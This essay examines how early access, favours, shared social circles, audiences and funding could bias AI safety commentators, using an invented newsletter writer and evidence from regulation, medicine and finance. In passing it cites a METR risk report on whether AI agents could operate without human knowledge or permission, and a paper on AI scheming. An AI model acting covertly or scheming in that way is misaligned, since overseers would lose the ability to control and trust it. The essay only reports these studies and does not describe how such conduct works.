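A developer can also make a commentator careful without writing anything down. Joan Pell, the invented newsletter writer, gets her developer's models five days early. Suppose she has found a flaw in its latest safety report, and publishing the criticism would be worth *b* to her, in satisfaction, reputation and service to her readers. Early access is worth *v* a month in the same units. She thinks publishing would end her access permanently with probability *p*. Her monthly discount factor, *d*, is the value to her today of one unit of benefit next month.

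If she loses access, she loses *v* next month, which is worth *dv* to her now, then *d²v* for the month after, and so on. The whole lost stream adds up to *dv*/(1 − *d*). She runs only a chance *p* of losing it, so she publishes if

*b* > *p* × *d* × *v* / (1 − *d*)

With *v* = 100 and *d* = 0.9, the lost stream is worth 900. If *p* is 5%, the threshold is 45, or almost half a month's access. Pell will drop any criticism worth less than that, even though she thinks there is a 95% chance that she would have kept her access. She is rather impatient at *d* = 0.9, because she values a benefit a year away at 28% of the same benefit today. If she plans to write the newsletter for decades and *d* is 0.99, the threshold rises to 495.

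The developer doesn't have to threaten her, or even know that she is worried, because *p* is her own guess. Even if the company has never punished a critic, that is weak evidence that it tolerates criticism, because commentators may have been too careful to find out.

In this simple version, a commentator drops small criticisms first and still publishes a scandal, so one famous attack on a developer is weak evidence that a writer is independent. A devastating story probably carries a higher risk than a minor complaint, and at *p* = 0.5 the threshold is 450. But harsh reviews may also win Pell new subscribers, or access to a rival developer's models, which raises *b*. The numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because *p* is the commentator's private estimate of the risk.

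Some testimony supports this worry. In July 2026 an OpenAI employee known online as roon remarked that early testers feel nervous about keeping developers happy. The remark is more interesting coming from someone who works for a developer that grants early access than it would be from a rival writer. But it is a general impression and doesn't identify a review that anyone softened.

METR has described the effect on its own work in more detail. Developers have given it access to models and the tokens to run them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this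 had affected the design of the exercise and some smaller judgements. Any company could withdraw silently before it had approved the release of its confidential information. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is normally good practice. But in its account, METR mentions only weak claims that were unflattering to the companies. Checking whether it was equally strict with flattering ones would require comparing the drafts with the final report.

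### Favours and motivated reasoning

Pell might never think about losing her access and still feel that she owes the developer something. In *Effects of a Favor and Liking on Compliance*, Dennis Regan (1971) had students work alongside a man who was secretly helping the experimenter. During a break in some sessions, the man brought the student a Coca-Cola they hadn't asked for. Later he asked the student to buy raffle tickets. Students who had received the drink bought about twice as many, and whether they liked him made little difference.

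A slanted review harms its readers, whereas someone who buys a raffle ticket spends only their own money. In *You Owe Me*, Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt (2017) tested a situation closer to the review. Participants chose between two producers' products on behalf of a client, and one producer could send the participant a small gift. The gift made participants favour the giver at the client's expense, although they had no future business with the producer to protect.

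Motivated reasoning, a subtler problem, is reasoning toward a conclusion one has a motive to reach while sincerely believing one is being fair. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the papers from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to try to settle it, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Each person also predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. When people learned their side before reading the papers, 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it afterwards, 6% failed, and the two sides' predictions were closer together.

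The experimenters assigned the sides, so earlier opinions can't explain the difference, and the accuracy bonus didn't remove it. Timing seems to matter because a person who already has a side reads each document with that side in mind. This suggests that an invitation is more likely to bias Pell if it arrives before she reads the safety report than if it arrives after she has written her verdict.

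Fear and motivated reasoning should leave different evidence. If Pell is afraid, her private opinion will be harsher than her published one, and her emails might show the difference. If she has talked herself into a kinder view, the two opinions will match. These experiments used brief encounters and small stakes, and an experienced reviewer may know about the danger and correct for it, perhaps even overcorrect. The experiments make it plausible that a preview could sway an honest writer, but they don't show by how much.

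### Shared friends and shared information

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which funders, evaluators and developers' staff work in a few buildings in a few cities. A safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area is likely to have close friends, colleagues or partners at the same organisation or at a developer. Transformer is itself part of this community, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. People also hold several roles over time. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and former chief operating officer who was also a founding adviser at Transluce.

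Friendship and status could sway someone, as the example of Kwak's bank regulators showed. But a close circle can also mislead people who feel no loyalty to it, because its members learn things from the same sources. If ten commentators attend one developer's briefing and all come away reassured, their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than one person's opinion, even though it looks like ten separate opinions.

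People who share information should also share mistakes, including mistakes on questions where no developer has anything to gain. Fear of losing access should affect only claims the developer cares about, which would help to distinguish the two effects. A shared mistake is harder to distinguish from a shared insight while nobody knows the right answer. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. An interpretability researcher could reply that many people chose the field because it was promising.

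The same closeness can push people toward alarm. Transformer also quotes *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper on AI "scheming", where a model secretly pursues its own aims. In the paper, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warn that researchers worried about AI may read too much into apparently rogue behaviour. Most papers reporting such behaviour come from a small, overlapping group of authors who have argued that human-level AI may be near. Summerfield and colleagues ask for more careful claims because they take the risk seriously.

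### What people choose not to cover

A commentator can mislead readers by avoiding certain subjects, even if every sentence they write is true and none flatters the company. Inside AI companies, this can begin before there is a paper to censor. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers who expected trouble asked themselves why they should start a project. He also said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. This is one anonymous person's account, and he was an employee rather than an outside commentator, but an outside writer who needs a developer's cooperation has a similar reason to pick an easier topic.

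*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial distraction", in which companies fund research that shifts attention away from the harm they cause. Coca-Cola paid for research linking obesity to inactivity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Inactivity and asbestos are harmful, but studying them more made sugar and cigarettes look less like the main problem. Similarly, an AI developer could pay for excellent work on how criminals misuse chatbots, and so draw attention away from its own security failures.

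Limits on comparison can have a similar effect. In its report on the four companies, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. That may have helped persuade all four to take part, but it also means that readers who want to know which company is most careless get less help from the people best placed to judge.

Finding an omission requires a list of what the commentator could have covered, compiled by someone else. Suppose such a list contains ten safety incidents at Pell's developer and ten similar ones elsewhere. If Pell wrote about four of the first ten and nine of the others, the difference would need an explanation. There might be a good one, such as a rival newsletter having already covered the other six thoroughly. The same check works for a writer who reports every safety test a model fails and none that it passes.

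### Readers

Audiences also reward and punish commentators, and they don't all want the same thing. Say Pell has 2,000 paying subscribers, of whom 400 work for developers and 1,600 are members of the public frightened of AI. Suppose harsh reviews annoy the first group, mild reviews annoy the second, and a tenth of annoyed readers cancel. She then loses 40 subscribers over a harsh review and 160 over a mild one, so she has a financial reason to sound alarmed, even as her early access gives her a reason to praise. Her reviews might look balanced on average even though neither pressure has anything to do with the evidence.

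Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2010) found in *What Drives Media Slant?* that the political slant of American newspapers followed their readers' politics, while the owner's identity explained little. Audiences may also influence what AI safety researchers say. Many AI safety papers appear online long before any journal or conference has reviewed them, and Adam Gleave, who founded the research group FAR.AI, told Transformer that researchers have less incentive to publish at conferences if their standing depends on "how many Twitter likes you get".

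Audience pressure should make a writer drift toward whatever gained subscribers last time. If Pell's tone changes after many anxious new readers subscribe, while her relationship with the developer stays the same, her access is a poor explanation for the change. Her private forecasts would also be useful, because if she tells friends that a disaster is unlikely but tells subscribers that it is coming, she has probably adjusted her message to the people who pay her.

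### Selection without persuasion

Money can shift what a whole field believes even when it changes no individual's judgement. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner (2017) modelled this mathematically in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. In their model, a community of scientists is trying to find out whether a treatment works, and some use methods that make it look better than it is. Everyone reports their results honestly and learns from everyone else's. A company then funds the scientists whose methods already favour its product, without asking them to change anything. Those scientists run more experiments, so their results make up more of the shared evidence. Their productivity also leads newcomers to copy their methods. The community can end up confident in the wrong conclusion.

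Holman and Bruner had in mind a real case involving drugs for irregular heartbeats. Companies supported researchers who judged the drugs by whether they suppressed the irregular beats, and the drugs did suppress them. A later trial measured whether patients lived longer and found that some of the drugs were killing them.

Suppose ten laboratories test an AI model that truly fails 10 times in 100. Five use a lenient method that finds 6 failures, and five use a strict one that finds 14. If each laboratory runs one study, the average is 10, which is correct. If the developer then pays the lenient laboratories to run four studies each, there are 20 lenient studies and 5 strict ones, and the average falls to 7.6. Suppose students then join the busier laboratories, so that eight of the next ten laboratories use the lenient method. The average stays at 7.6 even if the developer stops paying and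 each laboratory goes back to one study.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this "industrial selection" can have lasting effects in technology research, because funding leads to publications, publications lead to promotion, and senior scientists influence what others study. It may be enough for a company if the scientists it funds persuade regulators that experts still disagree, even if they don't win the argument.

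Commentators don't pool results as neatly as the scientists in the model do, and readers who know about the funding can give those results less weight. But a developer that gives previews only to mild reviewers could get a similar effect. A donor who funds only people who are already worried could bias the discussion in the opposite direction.

By choosing which writers get a preview or grant, a developer can change who gets heard without changing what any writer says. Comparing each writer's articles before and after the preview or grant wouldn't detect this effect. A researcher would need to know which writers asked for access and didn't get it, and usually only the developer has that list.

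## What must be shown before a commentator is judged captured?

Contracts, fear, favours and shared friends could all make Joan Pell's reviews kinder to her developer, but it is harder to show that they did. People who study regulators have struggled with the same problem for decades. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, recall dozens and perhaps hundreds of claims during the financial crisis of 2007–2009 that industry had captured its regulators. The claims were plausible, but few came with solid evidence. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder inquiry. If neighbours heard a father and son quarrel bitterly a few days before the father was murdered, the police should talk to the son, but no jury should convict him on the quarrel alone.

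### The standard for regulators

Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should describe the public interest specifically enough for someone else to refute the description. The accuser should also show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately pushed for the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive or gained from the shift isn't enough.

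This rules out a lot of familiar evidence. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission that supervised the railroads would come to share their view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that his letter, which scholars have often cited as evidence of capture, records only what one interested man expected. Likewise, an email in which a developer's press officer hoped that early access would soften Pell would show what the company wanted, but not what Pell did.

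Gains are weak evidence too, because almost any decision helps someone. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed". In 1927, for example, the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, which spared existing radio stations new competitors. Every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, supported the decision, and Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, find no sign in the historical record that broadcasters exerted improper influence. Many people nevertheless believed that the stations had captured the commission.

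Hardly any accusation meets the whole standard. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss think the best American candidate for capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' entry to the market, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove. They accept that they may miss some real cases, but think false diagnoses are far more common.

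### Four conditions for a commentator

The book also considers people who advise or inform regulators. In one chapter, Luigi Zingales asks whether special interests can capture academic economists. If they can, an honest official who relies on those economists' expertise could still end up serving the industry. AI safety commentators are in a similar position, but the standard needs two changes before it can apply to them.

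One is the baseline, which for Pell is the evidence available to her rather than the public interest. The other is intent, which Carpenter and Moss require even for cultural capture. But Pell's fear of losing her previews could change her reviews without anyone at the company wanting it to. Calling her captured therefore wouldn't imply that the developer had done anything wrong. Showing wrongdoing would need separate evidence.

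With those changes, an accuser should meet four conditions.

| Condition | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| She has a valuable tie that the developer can withdraw | A contract or email; launch-day reviews that bring in much of her income | The developer gives every reviewer the same access; the tie ended years ago |
| Her assessments depart from a stated baseline | She describes the same test results more harshly at other companies | Experts who don't know which company it is reach her verdict |
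| The departure serves the developer | Her mistakes mostly support claims the company wants people to believe | Her mistakes hurt the company as often as they help it |
| The tie caused the departure | Her view shifts after the tie begins and shifts back when it ends | She held the view before; untied writers changed their minds too |

All four must be true at once. Wei and colleagues make the same point about regulators, whose policy failures count as capture only if industry was involved and its influence left the public worse off.

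Capture means dependence, so the tie must be one that the developer can withdraw. A gift from years ago might still sway Pell through gratitude, as the gift experiments suggest, but that would be bias rather than capture.

A charge of capture needs a baseline against which to compare the commentator's judgment. For regulators, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one could ask whether industry has pulled policy away from what Congress's laws intended. Commentators have no statute, but they often state their own rules. If Pell once wrote that she would never call a model safe until outsiders had tested it, and then calls her developer's untested model safe, she has departed from her own baseline. The accuser's opinion of the model is a poor baseline, because anyone who disagreed with the accuser would look biased.

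Causation is the hardest condition to establish. Suppose Pell called her developer's safety testing poor in January, received her first preview in March, and called the testing respectable in June. The preview might have swayed her. But the company may also have briefed her at the same time about tests she hadn't known of. She may have been warming to the company since the previous autumn, and it may have given her the preview for that reason. Or the company may have hired a better testing team in April.

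Different evidence would support each of these explanations. If Pell learned something, she should be able to say what it was, unless a confidentiality agreement prevents her, and experts without company ties who see the same information should shift their views in the same direction. If she was already warming to the company, her autumn articles should show it. If the testing improved, reviewers without previews should have noticed too. Moss and Carpenter describe a similar difficulty with regulators of complex industries, who may need companies' specialized information and so look friendly to them while sincerely pursuing the public interest.

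Commentators sometimes provide evidence of causation themselves. METR admitted that its relationships with companies had affected its 2026 risk report. This is unusually direct evidence that a tie changed how an evaluator worked, but it doesn't show that the report's conclusions departed from the evidence.

### Weak and strong capture

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if special interests have made a regulation less useful but the public is still better off with it than without it. They call it strong if the public would do better to abolish the regulation, or to replace both the policy and the agency. In their concluding chapter they express this as an inequality. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss due to capture, and *η* the smallest net benefit that makes a policy worth having. Capture is strong if

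*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*

A reader could do the same calculation for a newsletter. Suppose Pell's reviews give a subscriber information worth 100 in invented units, she spends 30 in money and time on them, and *η* is zero. If capture destroys 20 of the value, she still gains 50 and should keep reading, perhaps with more scepticism about one company. If it destroys 90, she loses 20 and should cancel. A small distortion can also be enough to justify cancelling. If the reviews were worth only 35 to begin with, a loss of 10 would leave her worse off than if she had never subscribed.

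Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common among regulators, and say that strong capture is probably rare. They studied government agencies, so their work doesn't show how common either kind is among commentators. But it suggests that a writer could be slightly captured and still be one of the best sources available, so asking whether she is captured or independent is often the wrong question.

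### When appearance is enough

Anyone who waited for proof of all four conditions before taking precautions would rarely take any, partly because the developer often holds the missing evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) similarly argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments make strong evidence of harm harder to get when they demand it before requiring AI companies to be more open.

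An easier standard to meet is appearance, which requires only that a reasonable outsider who knew about a tie would trust the work less. METR's conflict-of-interest test, which Bak-Coleman applied to the evaluators themselves, is of this kind: whether a "reasonable person not affiliated with METR" who could read the full list of staff conflicts would have "materially less trust" in the result.

METR wrote the test for people working on a particular assessment. Bak-Coleman applies it to whole organisations, and takes into account donors who invest in AI companies, even when their money reaches the evaluator through a charity. He thinks evaluators can't just declare themselves independent and nobody can measure independence in absolute terms, so the test is whether a reasonable outsider would see them as free from undue influence.

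METR says it takes no funding from AI companies, can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, and will disclose in its reports any conflicts that it hasn't mitigated. But it does use large numbers of free tokens from the companies. A weakness of the appearance standard is that reasonable people could disagree about whether these tokens matter, because the answer depends on who they imagine as the outsider and how much that person knows about the work.

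The appearance standard suits the choice of an evaluator. A government agency deciding who should inspect OpenAI can turn down a former OpenAI executive who still owns shares without suggesting that he would lie. Nobody is entitled to the job, and an inspector the public distrusts would be of limited use even if all his findings were right. The agency would still have to weigh the loss of his expertise, since he may understand the company better than any other applicant.

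A claim that ties have distorted a particular person's view needs evidence of that effect, because the claim can damage an innocent person's reputation. A list of ties isn't enough. But an evaluator isn't suitable just because nobody has proved her biased. If Pell applied to inspect her developer, the agency could reasonably reject her for her conflict of interest and still defend her against the charge that the company had captured her.

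### How much does praise prove?

Most evidence about commentators shows more than a conflict of interest but doesn't prove that the conflict affected what they say. An outsider can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much such evidence should change how likely they think it is that a commentator is captured. The numbers that follow are invented.

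Suppose that 20% of writers with a tie like Pell's are captured. When the new model comes out, 90% of the captured writers would praise it, and so would 60% of the others, perhaps because it is a good model. If Pell praises it, the probability that she is captured becomes

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

Out of 100 such writers, 18 captured ones and 48 uncaptured ones would praise the model, so most of the praise comes from writers who aren't captured. Praise should raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that a writer is captured only slightly, from 20% to 27%.

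Only 2 of the 20 captured writers would withhold praise, compared with 32 of the other 80. If Pell withholds it, the probability that she is captured therefore falls to 2 in 34, or about 6%. With these numbers, a critic who collects only her favourable reviews ignores the more informative ones.

Now suppose someone discovers that Pell treats the same incident more gently when she thinks her developer was responsible than when she thinks another company was. If 50% of captured writers would do this and only 5% of the others, the probability of capture becomes

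0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71%

This evidence is much stronger than praise for the model, because captured writers are ten times as likely as other writers to produce it but only one and a half times as likely to praise the model.

The 5% may be too low, because the uncaptured writers include people who admired the developer before it gave them anything, and they might go easy on it too. If the developer prefers to give previews to its admirers, the figure might be 25%, and the same discovery would raise the probability of capture only to 33%.

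A critic also can't make a strong case just by piling up weak evidence. A cheerful writer with no ties to AI companies might well write five favourable reviews, so after the first review the others add little. If the critic treated all five as independent clues, he would wrongly raise his estimate of the probability of capture from 20% to about 65%.

### A disputed paper on AI policy

In September 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models, seventeen researchers published a short paper titled *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". The paper listed only their academic affiliations.

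Casper and colleagues objected that five of the seventeen, Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang, also had industry affiliations that the paper didn't disclose. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of World Labs, Together AI, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl. They said new AI rules might affect all of these companies. They argued that the omission fell short of the ethical standards for disclosure in research, and that a policymaker who knew about the affiliations might have read the paper very differently.

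In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the paper reflected only their personal views. Casper and colleagues replied that the note still didn't disclose the conflicts. When the seventeen and three new co-authors published a longer version in July 2025, they listed several company roles, including those of Li, Stoica and Liang. They also acknowledged that people have sometimes used calls for evidence-based policy to justify inaction.

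Casper and colleagues have a good case against the original paper on the appearance standard. The paper advised governments on how to regulate AI, and a reasonable reader would have wanted to know that one author was a Meta executive. The charge of capture is much harder to support.

Some of the ties meet the first condition. Meta could dismiss a vice president, who would then lose her salary and position. Founders, by contrast, may gain or lose directly as owners. If that influenced them, it would be ordinary self-interest rather than dependence on someone else's favour. The companies also do different things, so a law that hurt one might not affect another.

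It is less clear that the paper departs from a baseline. How much evidence a strict law should require depends partly on whether it is worse to regulate too early or too late, and people without ties disagree about that. Casper and colleagues argue that too high a standard leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to measure, but even if they are right, an honest researcher could have set the standard too high. A better test is whether Bommasani and colleagues applied their standard evenly. They warn that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good, but give no example. It is fair to criticize them for that, but one unsupported sentence in a short paper is weak evidence of bias.

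The paper's arguments also don't all favor AI companies. Companies that want to avoid strict laws would probably welcome its demand for strong evidence. But the paper also discusses transparency requirements for advanced models, suggests that a registry of capable models might help, and calls for systems to report harm after release. It says that much more powerful and risky models are likely in the near future, which seems unlikely to reassure legislators. Casper and colleagues find the paper's milestones too vague to be useful and worry that others could use similar arguments to stall regulation. They may be right, but the fact that others could misuse an argument doesn't necessarily mean its authors slanted it.

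Casper and colleagues offer no evidence that the affiliations caused the paper's conclusions. The other twelve authors signed the same text, and one of them, Arvind Narayanan, had argued in the book *AI Snake Oil* against acting on speculative estimates of AI risk. This suggests that people can reach the paper's position without the affiliations in dispute. But the twelve are an imperfect comparison group, because the 2025 disclosure lists company roles for some of them too, without start dates. Comparing what each author said about regulation before and after taking a company role would be more informative.

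Casper and colleagues explicitly complain about disclosure, and they never call the five "captured". But they raise the affiliations right after describing how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used biased science to delay regulation, and they call the authors' industry ties "conveniently hidden". That wording suggests a motive, which a list of affiliations can't establish.

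## What has been found about ties and judgement in other fields?

Across hundreds of papers, researchers can check whether people with ties reach different conclusions from people without them, though a single policy paper isn't enough to tell whether its authors' company roles changed their minds. Medical researchers have made such comparisons since the mid-1990s, and economists and management scholars have studied stock analysts and journalists in similar ways. None of the people studied were judging AI, so the results are useful only as far as their situation resembles an AI safety commentator's.

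### Drugs, tobacco and meat

The broadest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an organisation that summarizes medical evidence. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues pooled 75 papers comparing drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

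Lundh and colleagues found that manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the manufacturer's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 of 100 other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of 100 sponsored studies would. They rated the evidence as moderate quality for the results and low quality for the conclusions.

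Companies may sponsor trials of products that they have good reason to think will work. Or they may choose a weak rival treatment for comparison, which makes their product look better without anyone falsifying data. Standard checks for badly run trials didn't explain the difference, and sponsored trials were better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment).

A drug company that sponsors a trial, and sometimes runs it, has much more control than a developer that gives Joan Pell, the invented newsletter writer, an early look at a model. Pell doesn't run trials, but she does decide whether to call a test result "reassuring", so the most relevant finding for her is that conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83). That finding comes from only six of the papers.

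Many researchers report such comparisons as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those that also had other funders. That is 11.6 favourable trials for every unfavourable one in the first group and 4.0 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of 2.9. But the share of favourable trials was only 1.15 times as large in the first group as in the second.

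Review articles are closer to commentary than trials are, because their authors interpret published studies for other people. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 such reviews. Thirty-nine concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, and authors with tobacco industry affiliations wrote 29 of those. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer review status, the odds of reaching that conclusion were 88.4 times as high for reviews by affiliated authors as for other reviews.

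BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that 94% of reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties found no harm, compared with 13% of the other 75 reviews. The confidence interval for the odds ratio is very wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, partly because only two of the reviews by tied authors disagreed with the industry. Three quarters of the articles didn't disclose who had funded them.

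Passive smoking is harmful, so this is a rare case in which later readers know who was wrong. But tobacco companies could have recruited authors who already doubted the harm, which could produce the 94% without changing anyone's mind. Tobacco is also an extreme case, so the 88.4 figure doesn't show how strongly a preview would sway a newsletter writer.

In *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (2026), Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues reviewed 500 studies of meat and health published between 2014 and 2023. They classified each study's conclusion before they knew about any industry ties. Seventy-eight studies had a declared link to the meat industry through funding, an author's employer or a conflict of interest. Of these, 69% reached conclusions favourable to meat, compared with 9% of the 323 studies without ties.

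After adjusting for study design and quality, Teimouri and colleagues got an odds ratio of 16.4 (7.5 to 35.8). They describe the tied studies as "16 times more likely" to favour meat, but that figure compares odds. The share of studies favouring meat was about eight times as large among tied studies as among untied ones. For another 99 studies, they couldn't determine whether there was a tie. Of those, 23% favoured meat, as one might expect if a few had undeclared ties.

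The adjustment didn't account for differences in the studies' research questions. Teimouri and colleagues counted a conclusion as favourable if it reported either nutritional value or no harm. A trial showing that beef supplies iron and a survey linking bacon to cancer could both be right, but the meat industry has more reason to pay for the trial. Someone who read only the industry's studies would get a lopsided picture even if every study was sound, as with the research on inactivity that Coca-Cola paid for.

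### Analysts whose banks had a client to please

Stock analysts have more in common with Pell than trial investigators do, because they publish opinions about companies that can help or hinder their work. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the lead underwriter manages the sale for a fee. Analysts at the same bank then advise investors whether to buy the shares. In 1992 the Wall Street Journal published a Morgan Stanley memo proposing a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

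*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) covers 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Michaely and Womack found 214 "buy" recommendations in the companies' first year, 112 from the lead underwriter's analysts and 102 from analysts at other firms. Underwriters study a company closely before selling its shares, so their analysts might have known more and made better recommendations.

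A year after the recommendation, the underwriters' picks had trailed shares in companies of similar size by 5.3% on average, while the other analysts' picks had beaten them by 13.1%. The gap was 18.4 percentage points, or 15.5 after Michaely and Womack allowed for company size, industry and timing. Individual picks varied a lot, however. Of the underwriters' picks, 41% beat the benchmark, compared with only 51% of the others, so nobody could have identified a biased analyst from one bad pick.

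Michaely and Womack also found that, at 12 of the 14 main banks, the bank's own "buy" recommendations did better when another bank had managed the share sale. This makes it hard to argue that the underwriters simply employed worse analysts. The underwriters' analysts also tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which is when a client would most want help.

Yet a bank might win a client because its analysts honestly overrate the company. Michaely and Womack say their data can't decisively separate this explanation from a conflict of interest, so they asked 26 finance professionals which was more convincing. Of these, 23 chose the conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. The bankers' answers are notable for being unflattering to their own trade, but a survey of opinions can't establish what caused the bad recommendations.

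The analysts also had more at stake than most commentators. Those who helped bring in share sales could earn bonuses two to four times as large as their colleagues'. A launch-day preview is worth much less, so a similar slant in Pell's reviews would probably be smaller and harder to detect.

### Access as a reward

Pell can only guess whether she would lose the previews if she wrote a harsh review, but there is some evidence that companies punished stock analysts who criticised them.

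Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, tested whether managers give more information to analysts who rate their company favorably. They couldn't listen to private calls, so they looked at earnings forecasts, which should improve relative to other analysts' forecasts if an analyst is told more. They checked roughly 20,000 recommendations issued between September 1993 and June 2002. Analysts who upgraded a company gained significantly more accuracy than those who downgraded it. In the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006), Matsumoto says a company can shut out an analyst by, for example, barring her from meetings, not returning her calls or refusing her questions during conference calls.

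The pattern appeared before October 2000 but not afterwards. That month, an American rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure stopped listed companies from privately giving important information to selected analysts. The rule may have worked, but Chen and Matsumoto had less than two years of data from after the change and could have missed a weaker effect.

Their study is about what companies did, and it doesn't show that any analyst changed a rating. Matsumoto suggests that analysts who expect to lose information might hold back negative reports, but databases don't include unwritten reports. The parallel with AI is closest for the period before the rule, because developers can choose which newsletter writers get a preview. Pell would lose less than the analysts did, since she could still test the model once it was public. An outside evaluator that needs to see a model before release would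 lose more.

Access to managers remained valuable to analysts after the rule. *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (2014) reports that brokers who hosted investor conferences with a company's managers issued more accurate and timely earnings forecasts than those who didn't. A critic who loses access to a company may therefore become less useful to her readers, which gives her a legitimate reason to protect that access.

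Companies can also influence what the public hears by choosing who speaks. According to *Playing Favorites*, companies that called disproportionately on optimistic analysts during earnings calls tended to perform worse afterwards. As in Holman and Bruner's model of selective funding, this kind of influence doesn't require anyone to change their mind.

*Avoiding Bad Press* (Westphal and Deephouse, 2011) used a large survey to study journalists' relations with chief executives. Chief executives were more likely to ingratiate themselves with journalists when their company reported low earnings, and journalists who received this treatment wrote more positively about the company. After a negative story, chief executives tended to limit or cut off contact with the journalist who wrote it. Other journalists then became less likely to write negative stories about the same company.

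This last result matters for tests of AI commentators, because if a developer dropped Pell and ten other writers became more careful, comparing Pell with the ten would miss most of the effect. But executives don't choose which journalists to flatter at random. They may choose those they expect to win over, some of whom might have written a favourable story anyway.

### Advertisers and fund recommendations

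A sponsored podcast is in a similar position to a magazine with advertisers. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005) examined the mutual funds (pooled investments that the public can buy into) that five American publications mentioned between 1997 and 2002. Three were personal finance magazines, *Money*, *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* and *SmartMoney*, whose editors had publicly denied that advertisers influenced them. The other two were the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*.

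A fund had a 3.0% chance of making *Money* magazine's list of 100 recommended funds if its company was a heavy advertiser in the magazine, and a 1.3% chance if its company didn't advertise there. Comparing companies instead of individual funds exaggerates the difference, because big advertisers also offer more funds. In an average year, 84% of the fund companies that had spent more than $1 million on advertising in the magazine had at least one fund on the list, compared with 7% of those that hadn't advertised there.

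Reuter and Zitzewitz then allowed for each fund's past returns, costs, size and independent rating, and for how much its company advertised elsewhere. Another $1 million of advertising in *Money* still raised a fund's chance of a favourable mention there by 0.2 percentage points, compared with a typical chance of 0.5%. They estimate that advertising changed eight or nine of the 100 names on the list, and more than a fifth of the favourable mentions at the other two magazines. They found no clear sign that the magazines gave their advertisers fewer negative mentions.

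Reuter and Zitzewitz found no such favouritism at the two newspapers. This may be because fund companies supplied between 15% and 28% of the magazines' advertising revenue, but only 3.8% of the Journal's and 1.1% of the Times's. If so, it would help readers of an AI newsletter to know what share of its income comes from developers, as well as whether any does. Another possible explanation for the Journal's result is that the column the study tracked mostly mentioned funds because they were in the news.

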